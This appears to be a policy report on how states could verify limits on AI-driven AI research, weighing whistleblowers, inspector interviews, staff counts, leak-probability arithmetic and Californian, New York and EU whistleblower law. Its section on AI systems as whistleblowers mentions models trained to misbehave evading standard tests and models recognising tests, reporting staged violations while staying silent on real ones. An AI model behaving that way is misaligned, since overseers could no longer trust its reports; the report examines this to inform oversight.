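# Interviews, whistleblowers and staff counts as ways to verify the automation of AI research

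## What a verifier needs to learn, and why it would ask people

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI. Some researchers want states to agree on limits to AI research, including research done by AI. Others expect rival states to threaten to sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects. In either case, states would need a way to find out what goes on in one another's laboratories. Arms-control specialists call this verification, which means checking whether another party keeps to an agreement. The verifier is the state or international body that does the checking, and the inspected party is the state or laboratory being checked.

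Much of the work on verifying AI agreements concerns hardware, such as counting chips or metering data centres' power use. Human-source verification relies on people instead, mainly through reports from laboratory employees, interviews by inspectors, and comparisons of a laboratory's staff size with its output. Nobody has yet used these methods to check a treaty on AI research automation, because no treaty in force limits it.

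### The work that AI might take over

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into four stages in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Researchers begin with an idea, such as a hunch that some technique will improve a model or a question about why a model behaves as it does. They then design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large training run uses many machines, and someone has to watch for failures and step in. Finally, they analyse the results, which lead to the next idea.

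AI systems have gone furthest in writing code, and by early 2026 they generated half of Google's new code. There was less evidence at that time on how well they choose between research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks and sometimes outperformed human experts. Chan and colleagues also found little data on how well AI monitors training runs.

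The automation of AI research comes in degrees. A researcher might ask an AI system for hypotheses and do everything else by hand, or might pick the question and read the result while AI systems write the code, run it and draw the graphs. Research is fully automated when people no longer do any essential part of the work, as when teams of AI researchers carry out every stage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls research in that state "intelligence recursion" and distinguishes it from research that AI merely assists.

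The worry behind the distinction is a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research improve AI systems, and the improved systems do better research. A laboratory could run as many copies as its chips allowed, around the clock. Chan and colleagues note that evidence for such a loop is limited, and that a shortage of computing power could slow it.

A verifier learns little by asking whether a laboratory uses AI in its research, since every leading laboratory does. It needs to know which decisions people still make and whether their part is essential. Consider a laboratory in which AI systems propose, run and interpret every experiment, and an engineer approves each one with a click. On paper, a person takes part at every step. But according to Chan and colleagues, people oversee research only to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance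 by reviewing AI output for errors. If the engineer could not explain why an experiment is worth running, the click is a formality. Whether it is a formality therefore depends on what the engineer understands and how the engineer spends the day, and it is hard to see what instrument would measure either.

### Why rival states would want to know

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate the others, and that the others would not wait for this to happen. They propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to missile strikes.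 A project close to fully automating AI research would be an obvious target, because the feedback loop might give its owner a lead that nobody could close.

A threat of this kind needs a trigger that both sides can see. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that the United States might see China stockpile advanced chips, conclude that China is surging ahead, and sabotage what was really preparation for a national cloud-computing service. Or American intelligence might not learn of a new model architecture until it was too late to act. DeepSeek-R1, the capable, low-cost Chinese model released in January 2025, surprised senior officials in Washington.

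Arnold also argues that these errors are more dangerous because each side is aware of them. A state that believes its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence will expect an attack, and so has a reason to attack first. A fast breakthrough leaves little time to check a suspicion. Espionage could supply better information, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal it, so the rival has good reason to treat the spying as hostile.

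The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers argue for an international halt to superintelligence development, raised a related complaint in *Refining MAIM*. MIRI argued that the regime's red lines are unclear, that nobody can monitor them, and that sabotage may not set a project back far enough to make the threat credible. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

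If they are right, the objection becomes more pressing. A state that will strike on suspicion needs a way to learn that a suspicion is false, and an innocent rival needs a way to prove it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves called for measures to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", partly so that nobody would disable a data centre that only runs consumer services. They also list the professional activities of a rival's AI scientists among the things to watch, which comes close to treating people as a source of information.

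Rivals might also turn to a treaty. Researchers at MIRI published a draft in 2025 that would prevent the premature creation of superintelligence by controlling AI chips and restricting research. They argue that neither measure would be enough alone, because better algorithms and data would keep advancing AI even if the supply of chips stopped growing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from that draft and asks how governments could verify the research restrictions. It lists 28 methods, including whistleblowing, interviews, code review by AI and sting operations. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement enters into force. If so, a verifier would have to look for forbidden research that no person is doing.

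Governments are a long way from signing any such agreement. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces parts of the official texts. Both texts cover the same subject, although the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue aims to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

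Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has announced anything about who or what does AI research, or anything that gives one side a right to look inside the other's laboratories.

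### Why chips and buildings are weak evidence

Intelligence agencies have searched for secret weapons programmes before, but Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with much physical presence, and it can be done with few chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how few chips algorithmic innovations need. It lists 36 innovations used to pretrain two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the computation behind its experiments and record the capacity of the hardware. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that AI developers use in the thousands. The transformer, the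 design on which today's language models are based, came out of experiments on one machine with eight older chips, whose combined capacity was, by Barnett's figures, less than a tenth of a single H100's.

Few consumers own eight H100s, but Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

Most of the gaps in Barnett's estimate make it too low. It covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts. It also leaves out the many innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep secret, and post-training, the later refinement of a model, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Hardware needs are rising too. The computing capacity used to develop a new innovation has roughly doubled each year, and if that continued, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s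 in 2028, which would be much harder to hide. However, researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones sooner.

Concealment gets harder when a project tries to reach the frontier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test at scale, and hardware monitoring could detect the tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe security features inside chips, taps on the network that connects them, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. They designed this monitoring for activity that occupies thousands of chips for several months, but much research falls below that line. They also expect that states could circumvent the hardware methods until engineers have done substantial further work on them.

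Full automation would weaken the physical evidence again. AI systems that do research need chips, but a data centre running them is mostly doing inference, which means running a trained model. A data centre that answers customers' questions is doing the same, so the two would probably look much alike from outside. The traces that human scientists leave, such as job advertisements or papers that suddenly stop appearing, would also become rarer as AI systems took over their work. In Scher's account, a secret project needs both experts and computing power until AI becomes good enough at research, and after that needs only computing power.

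An inspector with access to the machines could learn much more. Scher thinks the best way to monitor laboratories that accept inspection is automated review of their code and of what their AI systems read and write. But someone would first have to show that these tools resist tampering and cover all the relevant chips. Governments could set up interviews and reporting channels without waiting for that.

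### What people can add

How far people can help depends on what the verifier already knows. A declared laboratory is one that the verifier knows of and has agreed rights to inspect. Its address and management are on record, but the verifier must find out what its researchers and machines do. A covert project is one that the inspected party hides, so the verifier must first discover that it exists. Scher's examples of established organisations are companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are highly capable and generally law-abiding. The example of a covert project is a secret state programme with its own data centres. One organisation can be involved in both declared and covert work, since a declared laboratory may lend staff to a project that it does not declare.

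A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a violation. Because the employee takes the initiative, whistleblowing can expose a project that the verifier does not suspect, and Scher expects whistleblowing and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Whistleblowing needs no new technology. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid over $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial violations. It is less certain that anyone would come forward. Baker and colleagues think this depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty, and a state can limit what each of them could report through compartmentalisation, where each person knows only a small part of the work. Long before anyone applied the idea to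 AI, disarmament writers proposed a broader version called societal verification, in which citizens and professional communities monitor a treaty.

In an interview, the inspector chooses whom to ask and about what. This is easiest at a declared laboratory, where the inspector can obtain a list of staff, though Scher would also question researchers and officials who might know of a covert project. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview personnel at the facilities they visit. Inspectors can put the same question to several people and look for inconsistencies. The weak point, according to Baker and colleagues, is that accomplices may lie without detection, and polygraphs offer little help, since scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview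 to guard against misconduct, but this could put a minder, an official of the inspected party, in the room with the witness.

A verifier can compare a laboratory's number of researchers with its results, without relying on anyone's testimony, and judge whether that many people could plausibly have produced them. If a laboratory halves its research staff and its models then improve faster than before, AI systems may well be doing the missing people's work. Chan and colleagues propose researcher headcount as one measure of automation, alongside how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital. They warn that no single measure tracks automation perfectly. More chips, better data or a stolen algorithm could also explain a sudden improvement, so a mismatch is mainly a reason to question the staff. The comparison is impossible for a covert project, because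 the verifier has neither the payroll nor the results.

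## Who in a laboratory would know, and how many would remain

A verifier who wants to question people, or hopes that one will come forward, first has to work out who knows anything useful. An electrician at a data centre can testify that the building exists and roughly how much power it uses, but cannot tell whether a scientist or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) chose the experiments running inside. A researcher may know who chose the experiments without knowing that the company uses a second building.

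### What each employee could see

Baker and colleagues matched kinds of violation to the employees who would know about them. A laboratory could make a false declaration about its work, use a known computing cluster for undeclared work, or run a cluster that the verifier has never heard of. The researchers and engineers who worked on any of these violations would know about it, as would the officials who ordered it and the technicians who fooled the monitoring equipment. The staff who run a known cluster might notice undeclared work on it. A hidden cluster has the widest range of witnesses, because people have to build, guard, maintain, supply and pay for it.

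Baker and colleagues were considering rules on the large-scale use of chips, so they did not ask who or what does the research. The table below starts with the roles they list, adds personnel staff, and shows what each group would probably notice as AI systems took over the research. The middle column is inference, much of it based on the indicators of automation that Chan and colleagues propose.

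| Role | What they would notice as AI takes over research | What they could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers and engineers | They direct and review AI systems instead of designing and interpreting experiments | Any violation they work on |
| Staff who allocate computing power | More chips run the laboratory's own AI agents, and the agents wait less for people | Undeclared work on a known cluster |
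| Managers and government officials | Who, or what, sets priorities and approves training runs | Any violation they order or discuss |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Computing takes a growing share of the research budget, and salaries a shrinking one | A hidden cluster |
| Personnel staff | Research teams shrink, or researchers move to projects without a name | Staff missing from a declaration |
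| Security staff | Which actions AI agents may take without approval, and who still enters the building | A hidden cluster |
| Data-centre builders and operators | Very little, apart from the size of the site and its power use | A hidden cluster |
| Suppliers | Very little, apart from orders for chips, energy and equipment | A hidden cluster |
| Technicians who fool monitoring equipment | What the laboratory wants to keep from inspectors | Any violation they help to hide |

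Researchers are best placed to describe the work itself, although they understand less of it than they used to. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes an AI developer's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". An engineer in such a team can testify that an AI system wrote the code, but may be unable to explain what it is for.

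Staff who allocate computing power could report a possible sign of automation without knowing anything about the research. At any one time in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The staff who find chips for these agents can see how the agents spend their time. According to Anthropic, Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. If the idle share fell towards zero, people might have stopped supplying that input. Better scheduling could produce the same change, so the fall would not prove this on its own.

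Suppliers and building workers know almost nothing about who does the research, but they may be the only outsiders who know that a covert project exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far can be matched to the company that owns them. Further tracing would probably still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a very large hidden data centre, which is partly why the study recommends whistleblower programmes. Hiding a site can also create witnesses. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a state that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites has to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one.

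### Counting the people who matter

Papers that announce new models often name everyone who worked on them, which gives a rough idea of how many people could know about a large project. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three models. The commentary on MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has newer counts that include several Chinese models.

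| Model | Developer | Listed contributors | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287, of whom 85 core | Baker and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254, of whom 712 core | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google DeepMind | 1,135 | Scher and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 529, of whom 222 core | Baker and colleagues |
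| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 | Scher and colleagues |

Companies decide who counts as a contributor, so the numbers are only loosely comparable. Even the two counts for Llama 3 differ, with Scher and colleagues finding 559 names. The lists also leave out many possible witnesses, such as data-centre workers, product staff and, in GPT-4's case, the Microsoft employees who ran the infrastructure. Still, the three Chinese teams are the smallest of those counted, and a small team has fewer people who might talk. The newest lists date from 2025, before the past year's surge in automation.

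Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough to allow a count. Scher and colleagues estimate, allowing for such gaps, that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier work. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, guessed in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. Broader definitions include many more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. In the 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter.

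That last figure is useful to a verifier looking for covert projects, which would have to recruit from this group. A verifier could watch for experts who drop out of sight. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the employment of people who used to do restricted research. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work partly so nobody would recruit them to build weapons. Some fields have so few specialists that a verifier could try to contact them all. For example, a state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices inside chips would probably need hardware security experts. Academics whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that there are 100 to 200 such experts in the United States and at least 200 in Europe.

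A treaty would shrink the group. Scher expects a ban to cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If the number of people fell in proportion, the 5,000 technical staff would become 50 to 500. Those who remained would be willing to break the law or under orders to break it, and a verifier could not expect many of them to volunteer a report.

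### Checking that the list is complete

A declared laboratory could leave names off the staff list it gives the verifier, or send impostors in place of people who know too much. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier compare the list with publications and social media, test whether each person has the knowledge their supposed job requires, and check whether the number of people in each role is normal. Anyone on a doctored list could also report the deception, so the laboratory would have to trust the impostors as well as the people it was hiding.

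These checks will probably get weaker. Researchers who publish nothing leave little for the verifier to compare, and as AI takes over more of the work, nobody will know how many engineers a laboratory normally has. A laboratory with a listed team of twelve might have hidden a hundred people, or it might no longer need them. Questions about the work would still expose many impostors, since it is hard to fake years of experience in front of another specialist. The verifier could also compare the staff list with payroll, door records and accounts on the computing cluster. Different departments keep these records, so a forger would have to alter them all consistently. But even a complete list would not show which of the staff also worked on a covert project.

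### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose that N people know of a violation and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability p of reporting it in a given year. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person who knows independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting within a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one report is 78% with 300 people, 14% with 30 and 2.5% with five. A report can therefore be likely in a large group even when each member is very unlikely to make one.

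The result depends on p, which few people have tried to measure. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing would have been exposed long ago. To estimate p, Grimes used three real secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) after about six years. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis, about 25 years after the treatment became available. Frederic Whitehurst publicised unsound forensic work at the FBI laboratory after six years of unanswered letters to superiors.

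Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. Dividing that chance among everyone who might have known gave a minimum value of p of about 0.0004% per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 0.0245% for the FBI. The table uses these values in the formula above.

| People who know | p = 0.5% (illustrative) | p = 0.0245% (FBI) | p = 0.0004% (PRISM) |
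| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 78% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.002% |

The illustrative value is about 20 times the highest of Grimes's estimates and about 1,200 times the lowest. A verifier who accepted Grimes's estimates without question would rely on whistleblowers only in very large projects that last for decades.

There are good reasons to doubt Grimes's estimates. He deliberately counted too many people. For PRISM he used 30,000, the entire staff of the NSA, although far fewer would have known about the programme. If only 300 had known, the same method would give about 0.04% per person. Also, none of the three organisations had an outside body that invited reports and offered protection, which a treaty could provide.

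An error in the other direction is harder to correct. All three secrets came out, and Grimes conceded that using exposed cases might make his estimate of p too high. Hagen (2022) develops this objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, drawing on the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a secret that has never come out, so the share of secrets that leak is unknown. Hagen adds that some people keep secrets for a living and should not be judged by the habits of talkative politicians.

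Readers also criticized Grimes's mathematics. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one called the input values "completely unsupportable", and the economist Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published models with changing probabilities as early as 1972. Grimes had used an equation valid only when the number of conspirators stays constant, so the original curves showed the chance of exposure falling again as conspirators died. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time, and maintained that the conclusions still held.

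Even after the correction, Grimes's model treats 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is a probability, as if it were the expected number of leaks per year. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the model's chance of exposure in the first year never exceeds 63%, even if everyone in the world knows the secret. With 300 people and the FBI value, the model gives 6.8% instead of 7.1%, so the difference hardly affects the cases here.

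Speed matters more to a verifier than it did to Grimes, who studied three secrets that lasted between six and 25 years. Coady observes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect to hand their research over to AI completely between 2027 and 2028. If the fear of a feedback loop is justified, a report that arrives six years late would be of little practical use.

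### Why insiders do not act independently

The formula assumes that one insider's chance of leaking doesn't depend on what the others do. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, openly assumes that leaks are independent events and that past silence has no effect on the chance of a future leak. But one employer hires, pays and watches everyone in a laboratory, so whatever keeps one of them quiet is likely to keep the others quiet too.

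Suppose there is an even chance that the laboratory has vetted its staff so thoroughly that nobody would ever report, and that otherwise each person has a 1% chance of reporting in a year. The average is still 0.5% per person, but for 300 people the chance of a report falls from 78% to 48%, because in half of all cases nobody would report, however many people there are. For five people it stays at about 2.5%. Shared loyalty or fear therefore lowers the chance of a report most in large projects, where the formula gives the highest chance, and a verifier cannot make up for this by counting more people.

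Compartmentalisation reduces N, the number of people who know about a violation. A laboratory may employ 300 people on a project and let only ten of them know that it breaks an agreement. If each of the ten has a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is about 5%. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided up operations so that no single leak would reveal much. Some large secret programmes have stayed hidden in this way.

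Research is harder to divide than many kinds of secret work, since people who do not know what their colleagues have tried will repeat the same failures. Baker and colleagues point out that employees can hold evidence without realising it. An engineer who is unaware of any violation may know how many chips a team used in March, and that figure may contradict the laboratory's declaration. If inspectors ask for such facts, the relevant N is larger than the number of people in on the secret. But they accept that enough compartmentalisation and loyalty might defeat this method too.

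Employees can also influence one another in ways that help the verifier, for instance when one report encourages others to come forward. By then the verifier already knows of the violation, so the later reports mostly confirm it.

### Automation removes the witnesses

Arms inspectors have always been able to assume that a large weapons programme needs many people. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on AI research automation could not assume this, because the violation is the replacement of human researchers, and the more of them are replaced, the fewer witnesses remain.

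Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover of AI research into three parts: carrying out the work, reviewing it and making decisions. By their account, the handover of the first part is nearly complete, and AI now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. AI is also quickly taking over review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. A few employees could do that reading.

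People still make most of the decisions, but AI is making more of them. People set the general direction of research, and senior staff such as chief executives and chief scientists approve large training runs and releases. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful task left for people was setting the direction.

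Headcount may give little warning of this. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable just before full automation, because AI will help each remaining researcher get more done. Headcount could stay high, or even rise, while some essential step still needs people, and then drop suddenly. A verifier might therefore have hundreds of potential witnesses until shortly before it needed them most.

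The chance of a report also depends on whether staff leave before or after the violation begins. If 300 people take part in prohibited research for one year, the chance of a report is 78% at the illustrative p, even if the laboratory dismisses them all on the last day. But full automation, by definition, begins only when people no longer do any essential part of the work. If five people remain at that point, the chance of a report is 2.5% a year and about 22% over ten years. The 295 who left would have seen the preparations but not the violation. They would still be worth finding, since they could describe which decisions the AI systems were already making when they left, and they might speak more freely than current employees.

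Baker and colleagues expect some human roles to last even if AI can do all the engineering, including those of leaders, staff who build or maintain data centres, and people who oversee AI systems in use. These people would be poor replacements for the researchers as sources. Maintenance staff see little of the research. Leaders know what is going on, but a violation would probably need their approval. A laboratory is also likely to choose its last few employees for their loyalty, so p would fall along with N.

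Some leaders do speak out. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) drew its cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Over 90% were insiders, and roughly 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. The typical whistleblower was well educated and successful in a large organisation. Because the 80% figure combines mid-level employees with executives, it is not clear how much reporting would continue if the mid-level jobs disappeared. The sample also includes only well-known whistleblowers, so it cannot show how many others in the same jobs stayed silent.

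Governments could require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, which would leave people who could testify about it. Chan and colleagues mention such a requirement as a possible safety policy. It would fail if the laboratory met it with employees who approve whatever the AI systems propose, though those employees could at least report that they approved proposals without reading them.

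A verifier could also place its own people in laboratories. Scher proposes stationing full-time auditors in high-risk organisations, modelled on the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The laboratory does not pay these auditors and cannot dismiss them, so the reasons that keep employees silent hardly apply. Two auditors might be more useful than 300 employees with a p of 0.5%, if they understood what they saw. They could work only at laboratories that agreed to admit them.

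### Could the AI systems report instead?

If AI systems do the research, they also have information about what research is being done. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated AI engineers to try to report violations and to refuse to help with them. These "AI whistleblowers" would take the place of human ones.

Some AI systems report what they find. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent assigned to spy on other agents discovered that they were communicating through directory names, and reported it. It also describes research in which Anthropic's Sonnet model noticed instructions planted in material it was reading and warned its user, sometimes to the detriment of the task. Both models reported to the people they were working for. A treaty would need a model to report those people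 to an outsider, probably against their instructions, and these cases are not evidence that one would.

A reporting model would also raise false alarms. Anthropic's monitors already flag one or two in every thousand records, which produces the weekly total of 100,000. An international inspectorate with a few hundred staff could not review that many reports from each laboratory, and would have to use other AI systems to choose which ones to investigate.

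The leak formula overstates the protection that a large number of agents offers, because copies of one model have all had the same training. For 30,000 agents, each with a 0.5% chance of reporting, the formula makes a report practically certain. But if the owner trains the model to keep quiet, all 30,000 keep quiet, so they count as a single witness.

Baker and colleagues accept that people could remove the reporting behaviour or never build it in, but they answer that whoever did so could become a whistleblower. This is a weak safeguard, because a few trusted engineers could probably retrain a model, and would need to do it only once for each model. At the illustrative p, there is a 1.5% chance that a group of three would produce a report in a year. An older model without the reporting training might even be good enough.

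Inspectors would have trouble telling whether the behaviour was still there. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to misbehave, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model might report a staged violation because it recognises the test, but stay silent about a real one.

AI systems produce detailed logs of their work, which could be more useful than anything the systems volunteer. Chan and colleagues consider these logs easier to audit than the work of people, and Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of employees. But the owner also controls the logs and could show inspectors only some of them. Scher discusses chips that run only approved models, which would make it harder to swap in a version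 that does not report, but engineers have not yet found a dependable way for chips to prove which model they are running. In a covert project, where no inspector had approved anything, the owner could use a model that had never learned to report.

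## What laboratory employees may report under present law

No treaty yet gives laboratory employees a right to report the automation of AI research, so they depend on ordinary employment law. That law affects p, the chance that any one insider speaks, because it determines whether employees can lose their jobs for speaking and whom they may lawfully tell. Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of the law. Hardly any law limits how much of its research a company may hand to AI, so an employee could know something important without having a violation to report.

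An engineer at a large Californian AI company might discover that AI agents now run most of its capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful, although the company has told the public that AI only assists its scientists. The table shows how four laws and one bill would probably treat a report of this. The answers are inferences from the wording of the laws, not court rulings.

| Law | When it would protect the report | Who may receive it |
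| --- | --- | --- |
| California's general whistleblower law | If the understatement broke a law | Managers, government and law-enforcement agencies |
| California's SB 53 | If the company misled people about catastrophic risk, or broke its own safety framework | Managers, the state Attorney General, federal authorities |
| New York's general whistleblower law (for staff employed there) | If the engineer reasonably believes that the company broke a law or endangers the public | Supervisors and American public bodies |
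| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | If the company misinformed regulators or neglected a duty under the Act | The employer, national and EU authorities, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in the US Congress) | If the company failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Managers and US government officials |

### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known companies above the computing threshold in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. The list has probably grown since.

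SB 53 does not require a company to disclose how much of its research is done by AI. But a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

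Whether the engineer can report the company therefore depends on where it understated the automation. If the framework promises that people review every experiment before agents run it, and the reviews have stopped, the company has broken the law and the engineer can report it. If an executive played down the agents' role in a podcast, SB 53 probably doesn't apply, because the remark was not about catastrophic risk. A harder case would be a company that tells the state it is unlikely to lose control of its models because people direct the research. That is a statement about catastrophic risk, and the engineer knows it is misleading.

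The company could reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which SB 53 accepts as a defence. There are several ways to measure automation, and a company can choose one that gives a low figure. The law would still protect an engineer who had "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke it. But the summaries are confidential, and the state must restrict access to them even among its own staff, so an engineer who knows what the agents do may never learn what the company told the state.

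SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger when nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The law does not list automated research, so the engineer would have to argue that the agents might escape control and that the danger is already specific and substantial.

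Only a "covered employee" can make that argument. The Labor Code, in FindLaw's copy, defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI notes that this might include everyone who works on information security if read broadly, or only part of the safety team if read narrowly. The law doesn't cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

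The people most likely to see research automation are capabilities researchers and the staff who allocate computing power, and this definition does not clearly cover either group. They can still report a violation of SB 53 to a government agency, because California's general whistleblower law covers every employee who reports a breach of any law. New York's law also covers contractors, and it protects reports of a danger to public health or safety even if the company has done nothing illegal.

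An employee with a valid claim gets fairly strong help in court. According to FindLaw's text of the SB 53 provisions, the employee has to show that the report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the effect on colleagues who might want to speak. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, against $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, and thinks a lawsuit by the employee would deter a large company more than the fine.

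LawAI is also unsure what would follow from a report. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law. A verifier, though, may care more about whether information gets out of the laboratory. SB 53 allows both offices to pass employees' reports to the federal government, but makes no provision for sending them to another country.

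### Federal law and the bills in Congress

No federal statute protects whistleblowers at AI companies in general. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protection, point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. The laws that protect employees of private companies mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud.

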